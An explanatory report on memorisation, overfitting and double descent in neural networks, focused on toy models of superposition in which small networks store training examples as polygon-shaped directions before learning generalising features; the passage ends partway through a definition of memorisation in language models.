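# Memorisation, generalisation and the interpretability of overfitted neural networks

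## What are memorisation and overfitting, and why does interpretability often assume neither?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. The network memorises when it stores information about particular training examples that can't be inferred from the general pattern of the data. It generalises when it performs well on unseen examples by using patterns that hold across the source of the examples. A network can do either or both. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of its theory comes from small models in which memorisation cannot happen.

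Training reduces a network's loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct ones. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over other examples from the same source that were not used to set the weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the usual formal definitions for a network h that sorts inputs into classes. The empirical error L_S(h) is the fraction of the training sample S that h gets wrong. The true risk L_D(h) is the probability that h gets a fresh example from the source D wrong, and the generalisation gap is |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|. Calculating the true risk requires knowing D, so researchers estimate it from the error on test examples.

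A network underfits when it misses even the regular patterns in the data, so its error is high on both training and new examples. It overfits when it does clearly better on its training examples than on new ones, because it has fitted random quirks of the training data along with the patterns. Overfitting is a gap between training and test performance, while memorisation concerns what the weights contain. A language model that can recite an obscure poem has memorised it, regardless of its test loss.

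### Size, exact fit and bad predictions

An overparameterised network has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training set exactly. A large network will still not fit every training example if there are too many of them or if it trains too briefly, and a network that does fit them all may still predict well on new data. Older textbook intuition was therefore wrong, in general, to assume that a large model will fit its training set exactly and that a model that does so will perform badly on new data.

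*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made memorisation hard to ignore. The researchers trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, after replacing every label with a random one. The new labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network could get the training set right only by storing it. The networks did this with unchanged training settings, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the networks, without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

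| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Each network has around thirty parameters for every training image and fits its training set perfectly or almost perfectly, yet test accuracy ranges from chance (10 per cent with ten classes) to 86 per cent. In the Inception row, only the labels differ. On true labels, the largest of the three networks has the lowest test accuracy, 33 percentage points below the small Inception network, so a network's design matters much more here than a modest difference in size.

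Regularisation, meaning measures that discourage too close a fit, does not explain the good scores either. The Inception network reaches 89.05 per cent with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), and about three points less without them. Networks can also fit random labels at a larger scale. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels, although nobody had tuned it for the task.

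Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they become n points in order, and gives each point its own hidden unit. The unit's output is zero up to a threshold just before its point and rises after it. Only one unit is active at the first point, two at the second, and so on, so one can set the units' output weights in order, each correcting the error that the earlier ones leave at its point. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. The proof shows only that such weights exist, whereas the experiment showed that ordinary training can find weights that fit arbitrary labels.

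Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when the class of functions a model can express has limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. It gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit random labels. Assuming that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network can express does not help, because training should then have failed on the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this does not refute the theory, since its theorems do not apply when their conditions fail. The good scores still need an explanation. The favoured one is that training picks out a simple function from the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of one function to good generalisation.

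The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests, less formally, that a network tends to learn a pattern common to many examples sooner than a fact about one example, because the pattern receives frequent, consistent updates during training and the fact receives few. This would explain why a network generalises from true labels even when it could have stored them.

### Double descent

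Overfitting looked dangerous for so long because textbooks plotted test error against model size as a U, with underfitting on the left and overfitting on the right. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the plot in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They found that test error follows the U up to the interpolation threshold, where a model can just fit its whole training set. Error then falls again, sometimes below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent. Related curves appear when the amount of data or the length of training varies instead, so adding data can make a model worse for a while.

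Ordinary linear regression behaves like this too, and *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona et al., 2023) uses it to show why. A linear model multiplies each input x by a list of P weights, β, and adds up the results. Fitting N examples exactly means solving N equations in P unknowns. With more examples than weights, there is usually no exact solution, so least squares minimises the total squared error instead. With N = P, the interpolation threshold, there is generally a single exact solution. With fewer examples than weights, there are infinitely many, and gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the one with the smallest weights overall (the minimum-norm solution) if it starts from zero. This is because every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction the inputs do not cover.

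A case with two weights shows the problem at the threshold. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both targets should be 1, but noise makes the second 1.1. The only exact solution is (1, 1), so an error of 0.1 in one target causes an error of 1 in the second weight. The model then predicts 1 for the test input (0, 1), when the correct answer is 0. With only the noisy example, the minimum-norm solution would have been roughly (1.09, 0.11), which is much closer to the true weights. Many examples would also have helped, by averaging out the noise. Two nearly parallel examples are the worst case because they determine the second weight from almost no evidence.

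The general formula has the same structure. Write each target as x · β* + e, where β* is the best possible set of weights and e is whatever even those weights miss, and let E collect these leftovers for the training set. The part of the test error that causes the peak is then

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) (x_test · vᵣ) (uᵣ · E)

Here each vᵣ is a direction in the space of inputs, σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and uᵣ is the matching pattern across the training examples. A term becomes large when the training inputs vary only slightly along vᵣ, the leftovers line up with uᵣ, and the test input extends far along vᵣ. Small values of σᵣ are most likely at the threshold. Each new example mostly repeats directions that earlier ones have covered, so the training inputs usually vary only slightly along the last direction when it first appears. Before it appears, the minimum-norm solution puts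 no weight on it, and after it appears, further examples add variation along it.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on synthetic data and on data about Californian housing, diabetes and life expectancy. Test error spiked at the threshold in each, and the spike went away when they removed any one of the three factors. The leftover errors can come from random noise or from a regular pattern that the model cannot express, and the effect is the same.

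The second descent is less dependable than the peak. N examples span at most N directions, so the fit misses any component of β* in the others, which adds error. In a later web version of *Double Descent Demystified*, the overparameterised fit predicts well on the housing and diabetes data but badly on life expectancy. Small weights do not guarantee good predictions either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved. The choice of horizontal axis is also disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Alicia Curth and colleagues in which several of the curves return to a U shape when plotted against a model's effective number of parameters instead of its nominal number, though that work does not cover deep networks.

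### Superposition with unlimited data

Loss curves show how well a network performs, but little about what it has stored. Finding that out requires looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers usually describe what is inside in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as curved lines in an image or whether a noun is singular or plural. The network typically represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers its units produce. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes others with overlapping directions appear weakly active.

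Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions by computing h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and then computes an approximate reconstruction, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

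When most features are active at once, the network represents the m most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. As the features become sparser, it represents more of them. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, form the corners of a regular pentagon. Sparsity makes this workable, because only about 2 per cent of these inputs have two or more active features. When a single feature is active, ReLU sets any negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative bias b removes small positive interference. Without ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit of representing extra features.

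Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the summed squares of all the features' projections onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features that point in opposite directions along the same line score 1/2 each, and five features arranged in a pentagon score 2/5 each. In larger models, the scores cluster at fractions like these, which correspond to pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and a few other regular shapes.

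All of this depends on unlimited data. A formula generates new inputs for every batch, so no example repeats. The network has no opportunity to memorise, because adjusting the weights to fit one example helps later only to the extent that other examples resemble it. It also cannot fit everything it sees, because two dimensions cannot hold five independent numbers without loss. Training loss and test loss estimate the same quantity, so overfitting cannot show up as a gap between them.

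The simplification lets experimenters check an interpretation against the true features, because they chose those features themselves. Nobody has such a list for a real network. Sampling fresh data also keeps the quirks of any particular dataset from affecting the result. The loss becomes an average over a known distribution, which can be split by how many features are active at once. When inputs are very sparse, the cases with at most one active feature dominate, and finding the best weights is close to a classical problem of spacing points on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would carry over.

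Researchers still build on the same model and keep its assumption about data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a version of it to explain why wider language models reach lower loss. They let some features occur more often than others, and adjust weight decay to control how much superposition the network uses. When superposition is strong and the frequencies are not too uneven, the loss falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width. This is because the loss comes from overlaps between directions, and the squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. Across four families of open language models, they found that the width-dependent part of the loss falls as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the prediction. But their toy networks receive new data at every training step, and they did not study how loss depends on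 dataset size. Their account therefore does not predict how a network behaves when it trains repeatedly on the same thousand examples.

Real training sets are finite, and some of what they contain appears many times. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the 2022 work covered only the infinite-data, underfitting regime, and they train the toy model on limited datasets. They also give a reason to expect the restriction to matter. A language model could recite passages of text by giving each passage its own neuron, but that would be very wasteful. Two memorised passages are never active at the same moment, which is when superposition works best. The geometry that packs features into a small space might therefore pack individual examples just as well. The 2022 work left open whether the same analysis would find the same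 structure if the examples were few or repeated.

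## What does a small network represent when it has few examples?

With few enough training examples, the toy network stores each one as its own direction in the hidden space. These directions overlap just as feature directions do when data are unlimited, so Henighan and colleagues describe overfitting in this model as holding data points, rather than features, in superposition. A direction that represents one training example is a data-point feature, whereas a generalising feature recurs across many examples and helps on new ones.

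### The finite-data experiment

The network is almost the same as in the 2022 work. An input x now has n = 10,000 features, each of which is zero with probability 0.999, so a typical input has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues rescale every input to length 1. The network has two hidden dimensions and again computes h = Wx and then ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The loss for each input is still the summed squared error, with every feature equally important. Since each input has length 1, a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1.

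The main change is that every update uses the same T training examples. Most of the other choices make memorisation easier or make it easier to see, and the researchers say they wanted the most extreme version of the effect.

Because the features are sparse, two random examples share an active feature only about 1 per cent of the time. Examples with no shared feature are at right angles, so fitting one need not disturb the other. The network represents examples as features most clearly when the examples are at right angles and similar in length. Having many features also matters, because with only a few features this sparse, most non-empty inputs would contain a single active feature, and storing the example would be the same as representing the feature.

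Rescaling gives the examples equal lengths. Inputs with far more active features would have had nearly equal lengths anyway, but at this sparsity they would have needed inconveniently many dimensions. Henighan and colleagues could also have used separate weights for compression and reconstruction, instead of W and its transpose. They think separate weights are closer to most real networks, but the hidden vectors would then generally have had different lengths and formed less regular shapes.

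Two hidden dimensions make it possible to plot everything on a page. They also mean that the network gains little from learning features, because it can represent only about five of the 10,000.

The training procedure also favours a close fit. AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, makes 50,000 updates, each calculated from the full training set. Its step size rises to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then falls gradually to zero. Elhage and colleagues had found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than networks with three, and very sparse features make the updates noisier. Full batches and long training help with both problems. In some experiments, Henighan and colleagues also trained several networks from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Weight decay is weak, at 0.01, so the weights can grow large enough to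 store many examples. Even so, the effect appeared only after careful tuning.

### Polygons of examples

The researchers plotted each trained network in two ways. The first plot shows the columns of W, one for each feature, as in the 2022 work. With a small training set, these columns form a disordered scatter. The second plot shows the hidden vectors of the training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, where Xᵢ is example i. These vectors lie at the corners of a regular polygon, one at each corner. Anyone who looked only at the features would conclude that the network had no clear structure.

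It makes sense that the network represents the five examples neatly but not the individual features. The examples contain only about fifty active features in total, so the training set has no information about the other 9,950. The network also doesn't need to separate features that occur together in one example and nowhere else, because it only has to tell the five examples apart.

To measure how much room each example gets, Henighan and colleagues adapt the measure that Elhage and colleagues used for features. The dimensionality of example i is

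D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all the training examples, including i itself. As with features, a score of 1 means a dimension to itself.

On a regular polygon with T corners and radius r, the numerator is r². The angles between corner i and the other corners are multiples of 2π/T, so the denominator is r² times the sum of cos²(2πk/T) for k from 0 to T − 1. The squared cosine averages 1/2 over three or more evenly spaced angles, so the sum is T/2. The dimensionality is therefore r² ÷ (r²T/2) = 2/T, which is 0.4 per example for five examples and about 0.067 for thirty. In the trained networks, the dimensionality is close to 2/T when the training set is small.

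The dimensionalities always add up to two, the number of hidden dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the dimensionalities of any set of directions add up to at most the number of dimensions. They also warn that the measure describes only geometry and does not establish that a network can recover what it has stored. For example, doubling the polygon's radius leaves every dimensionality unchanged, but the radius determines whether the network can reconstruct its examples.

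Not every run produced a clean polygon. Some networks put their points on two circles of different sizes and never merged the circles, leaving a wide gap wherever a point on one circle came next to a point on the other. The researchers treat these cases as failures of optimisation. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions were much less sensitive to the details of training.

With a very large training set, five features have long columns in W, arranged in a pentagon, and the columns for the other 9,995 are very short. Each of the five gets notably less than the expected 2/5 of a dimension. Henighan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the other features, whose small individual contributions add up to a sizeable part of the denominator. The hidden vectors of the examples also form a pentagon, because almost every example contains either none of the five features or just one. The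 few points elsewhere are examples that contain two or more. At training set sizes between the two extremes, the plots of the features and the hidden vectors are both hard to read, and the loss on new examples rises before it falls as the training set grows.

The network with the feature pentagon generalises only slightly. Five features out of 10,000 account for about 0.05 per cent of the squared size of an average input, so even reconstructing all five perfectly would barely reduce the loss on new examples. We learn much more from the experiment about what the network represents than about how useful that representation is.

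### Fitting any number of examples on a circle

Henighan and colleagues state that the network can store any number of examples as a polygon if the examples have unit length and are at right angles to each other, and the arithmetic has unlimited precision. This report's own derivation, below, shows why.

Take T examples of unit length, no two of which share an active feature. Space T points h₁, …, h_T evenly around a circle of radius r, and set

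W = Σⱼ hⱼXⱼᵀ

The product XⱼᵀXᵢ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so WXᵢ = hᵢ, and each example lands on its own corner. Now consider a feature k that is active only in example j, where its value is Xⱼₖ. When the input is example i, the network computes the following number for feature k before applying ReLU:

Xⱼₖ (hⱼ · hᵢ) + bₖ

If the input is example j itself, hⱼ · hⱼ = r², and the output should be Xⱼₖ. The bias must therefore be bₖ = −(r² − 1)Xⱼₖ. If the input is any other example, the output should be zero, and ReLU ensures this as long as the number is not positive. Writing θ for the angle between the two corners, this requires r² cos θ ≤ r² − 1, or

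r² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos θ)

The requirement is strictest for neighbouring corners, because the angle between them, θ = 2π/T, is the smallest. Features that appear in none of the examples can have zero weights and zero bias. The network then reconstructs every training example exactly.

With five examples, the smallest squared radius is about 1.45. If a feature has the value 0.5 in its example, its bias is about −0.22. For its own example, the network computes 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.5, which is correct. For a neighbouring example, the overlap contributes 0.22, and the bias cancels it. The two remaining examples give negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar adjustment in their pentagon of features, where the directions changed length to compensate for the negative bias.

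Two unit-length examples at right angles are √2 apart, and the condition requires their hidden vectors to be at least that far apart too. To fit T points spaced √2 apart, a circle needs a radius of about T/4.4.

| Examples (T) | Angle between neighbours | Smallest squared radius | Sum of squared entries of W | Dimensionality of each example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 72° | 1.45 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
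| 10 | 36° | 5.24 | 52 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 12° | 46 | 1,373 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 50,677 | 0.02 |

The examples therefore all fit, but each additional one makes the weights larger. Weight decay opposes this growth, which is why a weak setting helps. Precision also limits how many examples the network can tell apart. With 30 examples, the network distinguishes an example from its neighbour by computing 45.8 − 44.8 in one case and 44.8 − 44.8 in the other, so the results differ by 1. With 100 examples, the numbers are above 500 and the difference is still 1. Shi and colleagues give a general version of this limit. If each of m hidden coordinates lies between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, the hidden vector can take at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable values. Larger activations and finer precision both raise this limit, and if either is unbounded, there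 is no limit.

The derivation also makes the idealised assumption that no two examples share an active feature. With ten active features per example, this is possible only for up to about a thousand examples, and random examples start to overlap much sooner. Among 30 random examples, about four pairs share a feature. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors and the columns of W grew longer until around T = 30, as the derivation predicts, but then became much shorter at larger T, which it does not explain.

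The feature plot looks disordered because the columns of W are by-products of storing the examples. If feature k appears only in example j, column k is Xⱼₖhⱼ, so the feature points in the same direction as its example, and its length depends on its value in that example. If several examples share the feature, the column is a sum of several such terms. Plotting the columns on their own therefore hides the pattern.

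A network that has memorised its few training examples does not generalise to new inputs. A new input that shares no active feature with the stored examples produces a hidden vector of zero, an output of zero and a loss of 1. If the input shares a single active feature with one of them, the signal is usually too weak to overcome the negative biases, and the output is again zero.

### Why features do not form such large polygons

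The large polygons work because a stored example has exactly the same strength every time. Suppose the input is a fainter copy of a stored example, with every value multiplied by t. The signal shrinks in proportion, but the bias stays the same. By the same derivation, the output is zero once t falls below 1 − 1/r². The copy can lose 69 per cent of its strength before this happens when there are five stored examples, but only 2.2 per cent when there are thirty.

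Features vary in strength from one input to the next, so such a finely balanced bias does not work for them. Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a negative bias removes small amounts of interference but also shrinks the signals that should get through. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analysed polygons of features in the same network, again with two hidden dimensions. They gave each input exactly one active feature of random strength and averaged the loss over the whole distribution. They proved that regular polygons of four to eight features are critical points, where the loss is level in every direction, so training can pause or settle there. They conjecture that, with more than eight features, a polygon containing all of them is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of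 four.

These feature polygons also reconstruct their inputs imperfectly. Chen and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.048 for a hexagon of six features, about a seventh of the loss from outputting zeros. A polygon of stored examples looks similar in a plot, but it is under different constraints and can have a loss of zero with any number of corners.

The choice of loss also matters. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative models of superposition*, removed the ReLU and scored only one target feature for each input, so false signals on the other outputs did not increase the loss. In a quick experiment, their network gave a direction to each of 100 features in two dimensions, although many other features were weakly active at the same time. When they activated the features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them. A commenter objected that ignoring the inactive features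 makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network also has to recover its features without false signals. In the experiments by Henighan and colleagues, false signals increase the loss, and the biases and large weights remove them.

### Two replications

Henighan and colleagues published two outside replications alongside their own results. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiments with two hidden dimensions. He found the same progression from polygons of examples, through a disordered middle range, to a pentagon of features, but the numbers differed substantially.

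| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disordered middle range begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Generalising features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
| Highest loss on new examples | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Jermyn's biases also peaked at roughly three times the size of those in the original. Repeated runs gave the same discrepancies, and Jermyn could not find their cause despite following the published description as closely as possible. Henighan and colleagues replied that some training setting probably differed, though they did not know which. They were not very concerned, because they cared that the transition exists, not where it occurs in a toy problem.

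That is a fair answer about the polygons, but the difference in loss is large. A loss of 1.01 is barely worse than outputting zeros, while a loss of 5,000 means that the typical error on a new input is about seventy times as long as the input. The two sets of networks stored their examples in a similar geometry but behaved very differently on new inputs, so the geometry alone does not predict how badly an overfitted network will fail.

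Jermyn observed that the biases were smaller overall than the weights for the smallest training sets and became larger than the weights as T grew, which agrees with the derivation above. In the idealised polygon, the ratio of the biases' overall size to that of the weights is (r² − 1)/r, which passes 1 at seven examples.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, repeated the experiment with a different set-up. He used 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99, so about ten were active per input, as in the original. The features and hidden vectors were arranged in very similar ways to those in the original experiment. The loss on new examples also rose and fell when he used other loss functions or added an extra ReLU between the layers, and he concluded that this pattern should be common in many settings. These results are better evidence of robustness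 than an exact copy would have been, though all the evidence still comes from small networks and synthetic data.

### One example repeated five times

In the experiments so far, each example appeared once in the training set, and the networks clearly represented either mostly examples or mostly features. Real datasets contain many examples that appear once and some that appear repeatedly. Jermyn tested a simple version of this with T = 30,000 examples, enough for the network to learn generalising features. One of the examples appeared five times.

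The trained network still had five main directions. Four represented generalising features, and the fifth represented the repeated example, which had displaced the usual feature. When several examples were repeated, each displaced one feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned none of the usual features. Repeating an example only two or three times generally made no difference.

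Jermyn offered a rough explanation based on how much each option reduces the loss. In 30,000 examples, a given feature is active about 30 times, so representing it helps about 30 times. An example with ten active features that appears five times contains 50 activations, so storing it helps more. In general, a feature is active T(1 − S) times, where S is the probability that it is zero, and R copies of an example contain Rn(1 − S) activations. Storing the example is the better choice when

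R > T/n

The sparsity cancels out, and for T = 30,000 and n = 10,000 the threshold is three copies. This fits the observation that two or three copies made no difference and five did. Jermyn then varied the number of repeats and the size of the dataset, for networks with 10,000 features and with 1,000. When T/n was large, the boundary followed R = 0.4 T/n, which is the predicted relation with a constant that the rough argument had left out. When T/n was small, memorising an example took more repeats than the formula predicts. The results were noisy, and the test for memorisation was crude because Jermyn counted an example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1 per cent.

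Near the boundary, some networks stored the repeated example partway through training and then lost it. Similarly, when all 10,000 examples were different, some networks briefly learned generalising features but had lost them by the end of training. What a network represents near a transition can therefore depend on when training stops.

This experiment is closer to how a language model trains, on vast amounts of varied text in which some passages recur many times. It shows that stored examples and general features can share one small space and compete for it, and that a handful of copies among tens of thousands of examples can be enough to displace a feature. The researcher can tell which corner is the stored example in the toy network because the true features are known, but in a real network a direction for one repeated passage might be hard to distinguish from a direction for a rare but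 genuine pattern.

### Beyond the toy network

Henighan and colleagues described their investigation as very preliminary and their account of overfitting as naive, and they expected the account to be too simple. They thought the most obvious open question was whether it applies to real models. Features in real networks are probably not at right angles, and a memorised example will usually activate some general features too, so it will not have a direction entirely to itself.

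Chris Olah, one of the authors, tried a first step towards real data, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training examples are known even though the true features are not, so researchers can still measure the examples' dimensionality. To allow for shared features, Olah changed the measure to

Dᵢ* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

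which looks for the direction v along which example i stands out most from the rest. Most digits had similar scores. A few scored almost 100 times higher than a typical digit, and these tended to be oddly written. Olah found it tempting to think that the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn examined this measure in more detail in *More findings on maximal data dimension* and reproduced the distribution of scores and the strange-looking digits that scored highest. But the scores hardly changed during training. A network with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything, already gave nearly the same distribution and ranking of examples. Hobbhahn had no good explanation for this but still thought the measure captured something meaningful. The simplest explanation is that a high score on MNIST mostly reflects how unusual an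 image is, whether or not the network has stored it.

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) also links small datasets to memorisation, using convolutional autoencoders that compress each image to 128 numbers and then reconstruct it. These networks memorised more of their training data when they were trained on smaller subsets of the real-image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR. The experiment did not test whether each stored image had a direction of its own.

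## What decides when a network stops storing examples and learns features?

In the toy network, features replace stored examples once each feature has appeared about ten times in the training data. In small language models, a similar change happens when the training data contain more information than the model can hold. These findings suggest two different causes, enough evidence about each feature and too little room to store examples.

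### The bump in test loss

As Henighan and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 700 examples to 5,000, their toy network went from storing examples to learning features, with a disordered range in between. The loss on new examples rose in this range and then fell, which is double descent as a function of dataset size.

One unusual training set could produce a bump like this by chance, for example if its examples happened to be at right angles, which makes them easy to store. Henighan and colleagues therefore trained four networks on different random datasets at every size and averaged their losses, and the bump remained. They also varied the number of hidden dimensions, m, alongside the number of examples, T, and found that increasing either one can raise the test loss in some regions of this grid. So the bump is not an artefact of having only two hidden dimensions, nor of poor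 optimisation, since training was much more consistent above three dimensions. It is largest when weight decay is weak, and it also depends on the length of training.

Many demonstrations of double descent add random errors to the training labels. The toy network has no such errors, because each target is an exact copy of its input. But two hidden numbers cannot encode 10,000 features without some reconstruction error, and Henighan and colleagues think this error acts as noise. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the leftover errors behind the peak in linear regression need not be random.

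Schaeffer and colleagues also question how sharply data-point features differ from generalising features. Let X be a table of training inputs with one example per row, and let y be the list of targets. For a new input x, linear regression predicts

x · (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy with more examples than weights, and

x · Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y with fewer examples than weights.

The matrix XᵀX measures how the input features vary together, XXᵀ measures how similar the training examples are to each other, and the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. An overparameterised linear model can therefore make its prediction entirely from the new input's similarity to stored examples. Such models often predict well, so storing examples does not in itself prevent generalisation. It does prevent it in the toy network, because a new input is rarely very similar to a stored example. Even when the two overlap, they usually share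 only one of about ten active features, which is too little to reconstruct the input.

Test loss can also fall again when there is no real connection between images and labels to learn. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of about 2.303. Near the interpolation threshold, the networks' average loss was 8.659, because they made confident but baseless predictions. Wider networks had a lower loss.

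Cheng and Spiegel used a noisy form of gradient descent, with a mild preference for small weights, to sample many sets of weights at each width. When they averaged the predicted probabilities, the loss stayed close to 2.303 and the peak disappeared. They conclude that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network. Averaging alone is probably not enough to remove it, because the loss still rose near the threshold when they averaged 16 ordinarily trained networks. Either way, a second descent is poor evidence that a network has learned features, and finding out whether it has requires looking at what the network represents.

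### Jermyn's two tests

Jermyn asked what sets the dataset size at which features appear. Henighan and colleagues had suggested two possible answers to him, and they published his tests with their paper. In each test, he tracked the largest dimensionality of any feature, which jumps when the network starts to represent features.

One suggestion was that features appear when the network can no longer store all the examples. The toy network can fit more examples around its circle only by using larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If this limit causes the jump to features, stronger weight decay should make features appear in smaller datasets. Jermyn varied the strength of weight decay, and the jump stayed at the same dataset size.

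The other suggestion was that a network has to see a feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from others. Suppose feature 17 appears in only one training example, along with nine other features. Nothing in the data distinguishes feature 17 from the other nine, so the network can only learn the group. If feature 17 also appears in other examples with different features, it is the only thing these examples have in common.

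A feature that is zero with probability S appears about T(1 − S) times in T examples. If the switch from storing examples to learning features depends on how often each feature recurs, it should happen at a fixed value of T(1 − S), however sparse the features are. Jermyn found that networks trained with very different sparsities learned generalising features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times.

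The number ten is approximate. At the standard sparsity of 0.999, a feature occurs about ten times in 10,000 examples, but the network learned features after about five occurrences of each in the original experiment and about twenty in Jermyn's replication. Ten occurrences is also more than the network should need just to tell features apart. Two examples that both contain feature 17 share another active feature less than 1 per cent of the time, so two occurrences would usually be enough to identify it.

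The rest may come from how much each option reduces the loss. Under Jermyn's rule for repeated examples, storing an example is worthwhile when it appears more than about T/n times, where T is the number of training examples and n is the number of features. For an example that appears once, the threshold is T = n, or 10,000 examples. At that point each feature has appeared ten times and each example contains ten active features, so representing a feature helps about as often as storing an example does.

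This reasoning and the ten-occurrence rule agree only because a typical input has ten active features. If S falls to 0.99 while n stays at 10,000, an input has about a hundred active features. The break-even point is still 10,000 examples, but each feature has appeared ten times after only 1,000 examples. Jermyn's results line up when measured by occurrences per feature, which favours the recurrence explanation, provided n stayed fixed while S changed.

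The recurrence explanation works less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, where the curves for different sparsities no longer line up neatly. Jermyn was also puzzled that the largest feature dimensionality declined as the dataset kept growing after the switch, and he thought something else might also be involved.

His weight-decay test does not exclude every explanation based on storage, either. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks that learn addition with remainders, where a memorised solution competes with a general one. Memorising requires larger weights with each added example, while the general solution needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. At some critical dataset size, the two solutions need equally large weights. Changing the strength of weight decay changes the penalty on large weights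 but not the ratio between the sizes the two solutions need, so it should not change the critical dataset size. When they took networks that had learned the general solution and continued training them on fewer examples, test accuracy collapsed at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

A network can therefore switch because storing more examples requires larger weights, even if changing the weight decay doesn't move the point at which it switches. But both solutions to the addition task fit the training set, whereas a pentagon of five features leaves almost all of the toy network's loss in place. In the toy network, smaller weights come with a much worse fit, so the strength of weight decay should matter more. Jermyn's result is still evidence against the idea that storage simply fails, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

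### Measuring storage in bits

Weight decay limits storage only indirectly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how many bits a model can store.

They needed a definition of memorisation that excludes generalisation. Many studies treat a text as memorised if a prompt can make the model produce it. But a model that can do arithmetic may give the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen it in training, and prompts exist that make language models output almost any string. Morris and colleagues instead ask how much better the trained model compresses a text than a reference model does. The reference model stands in for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. For a text x, a trained model θ̂ and a reference model θ, they define unintended memorisation as

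K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂)

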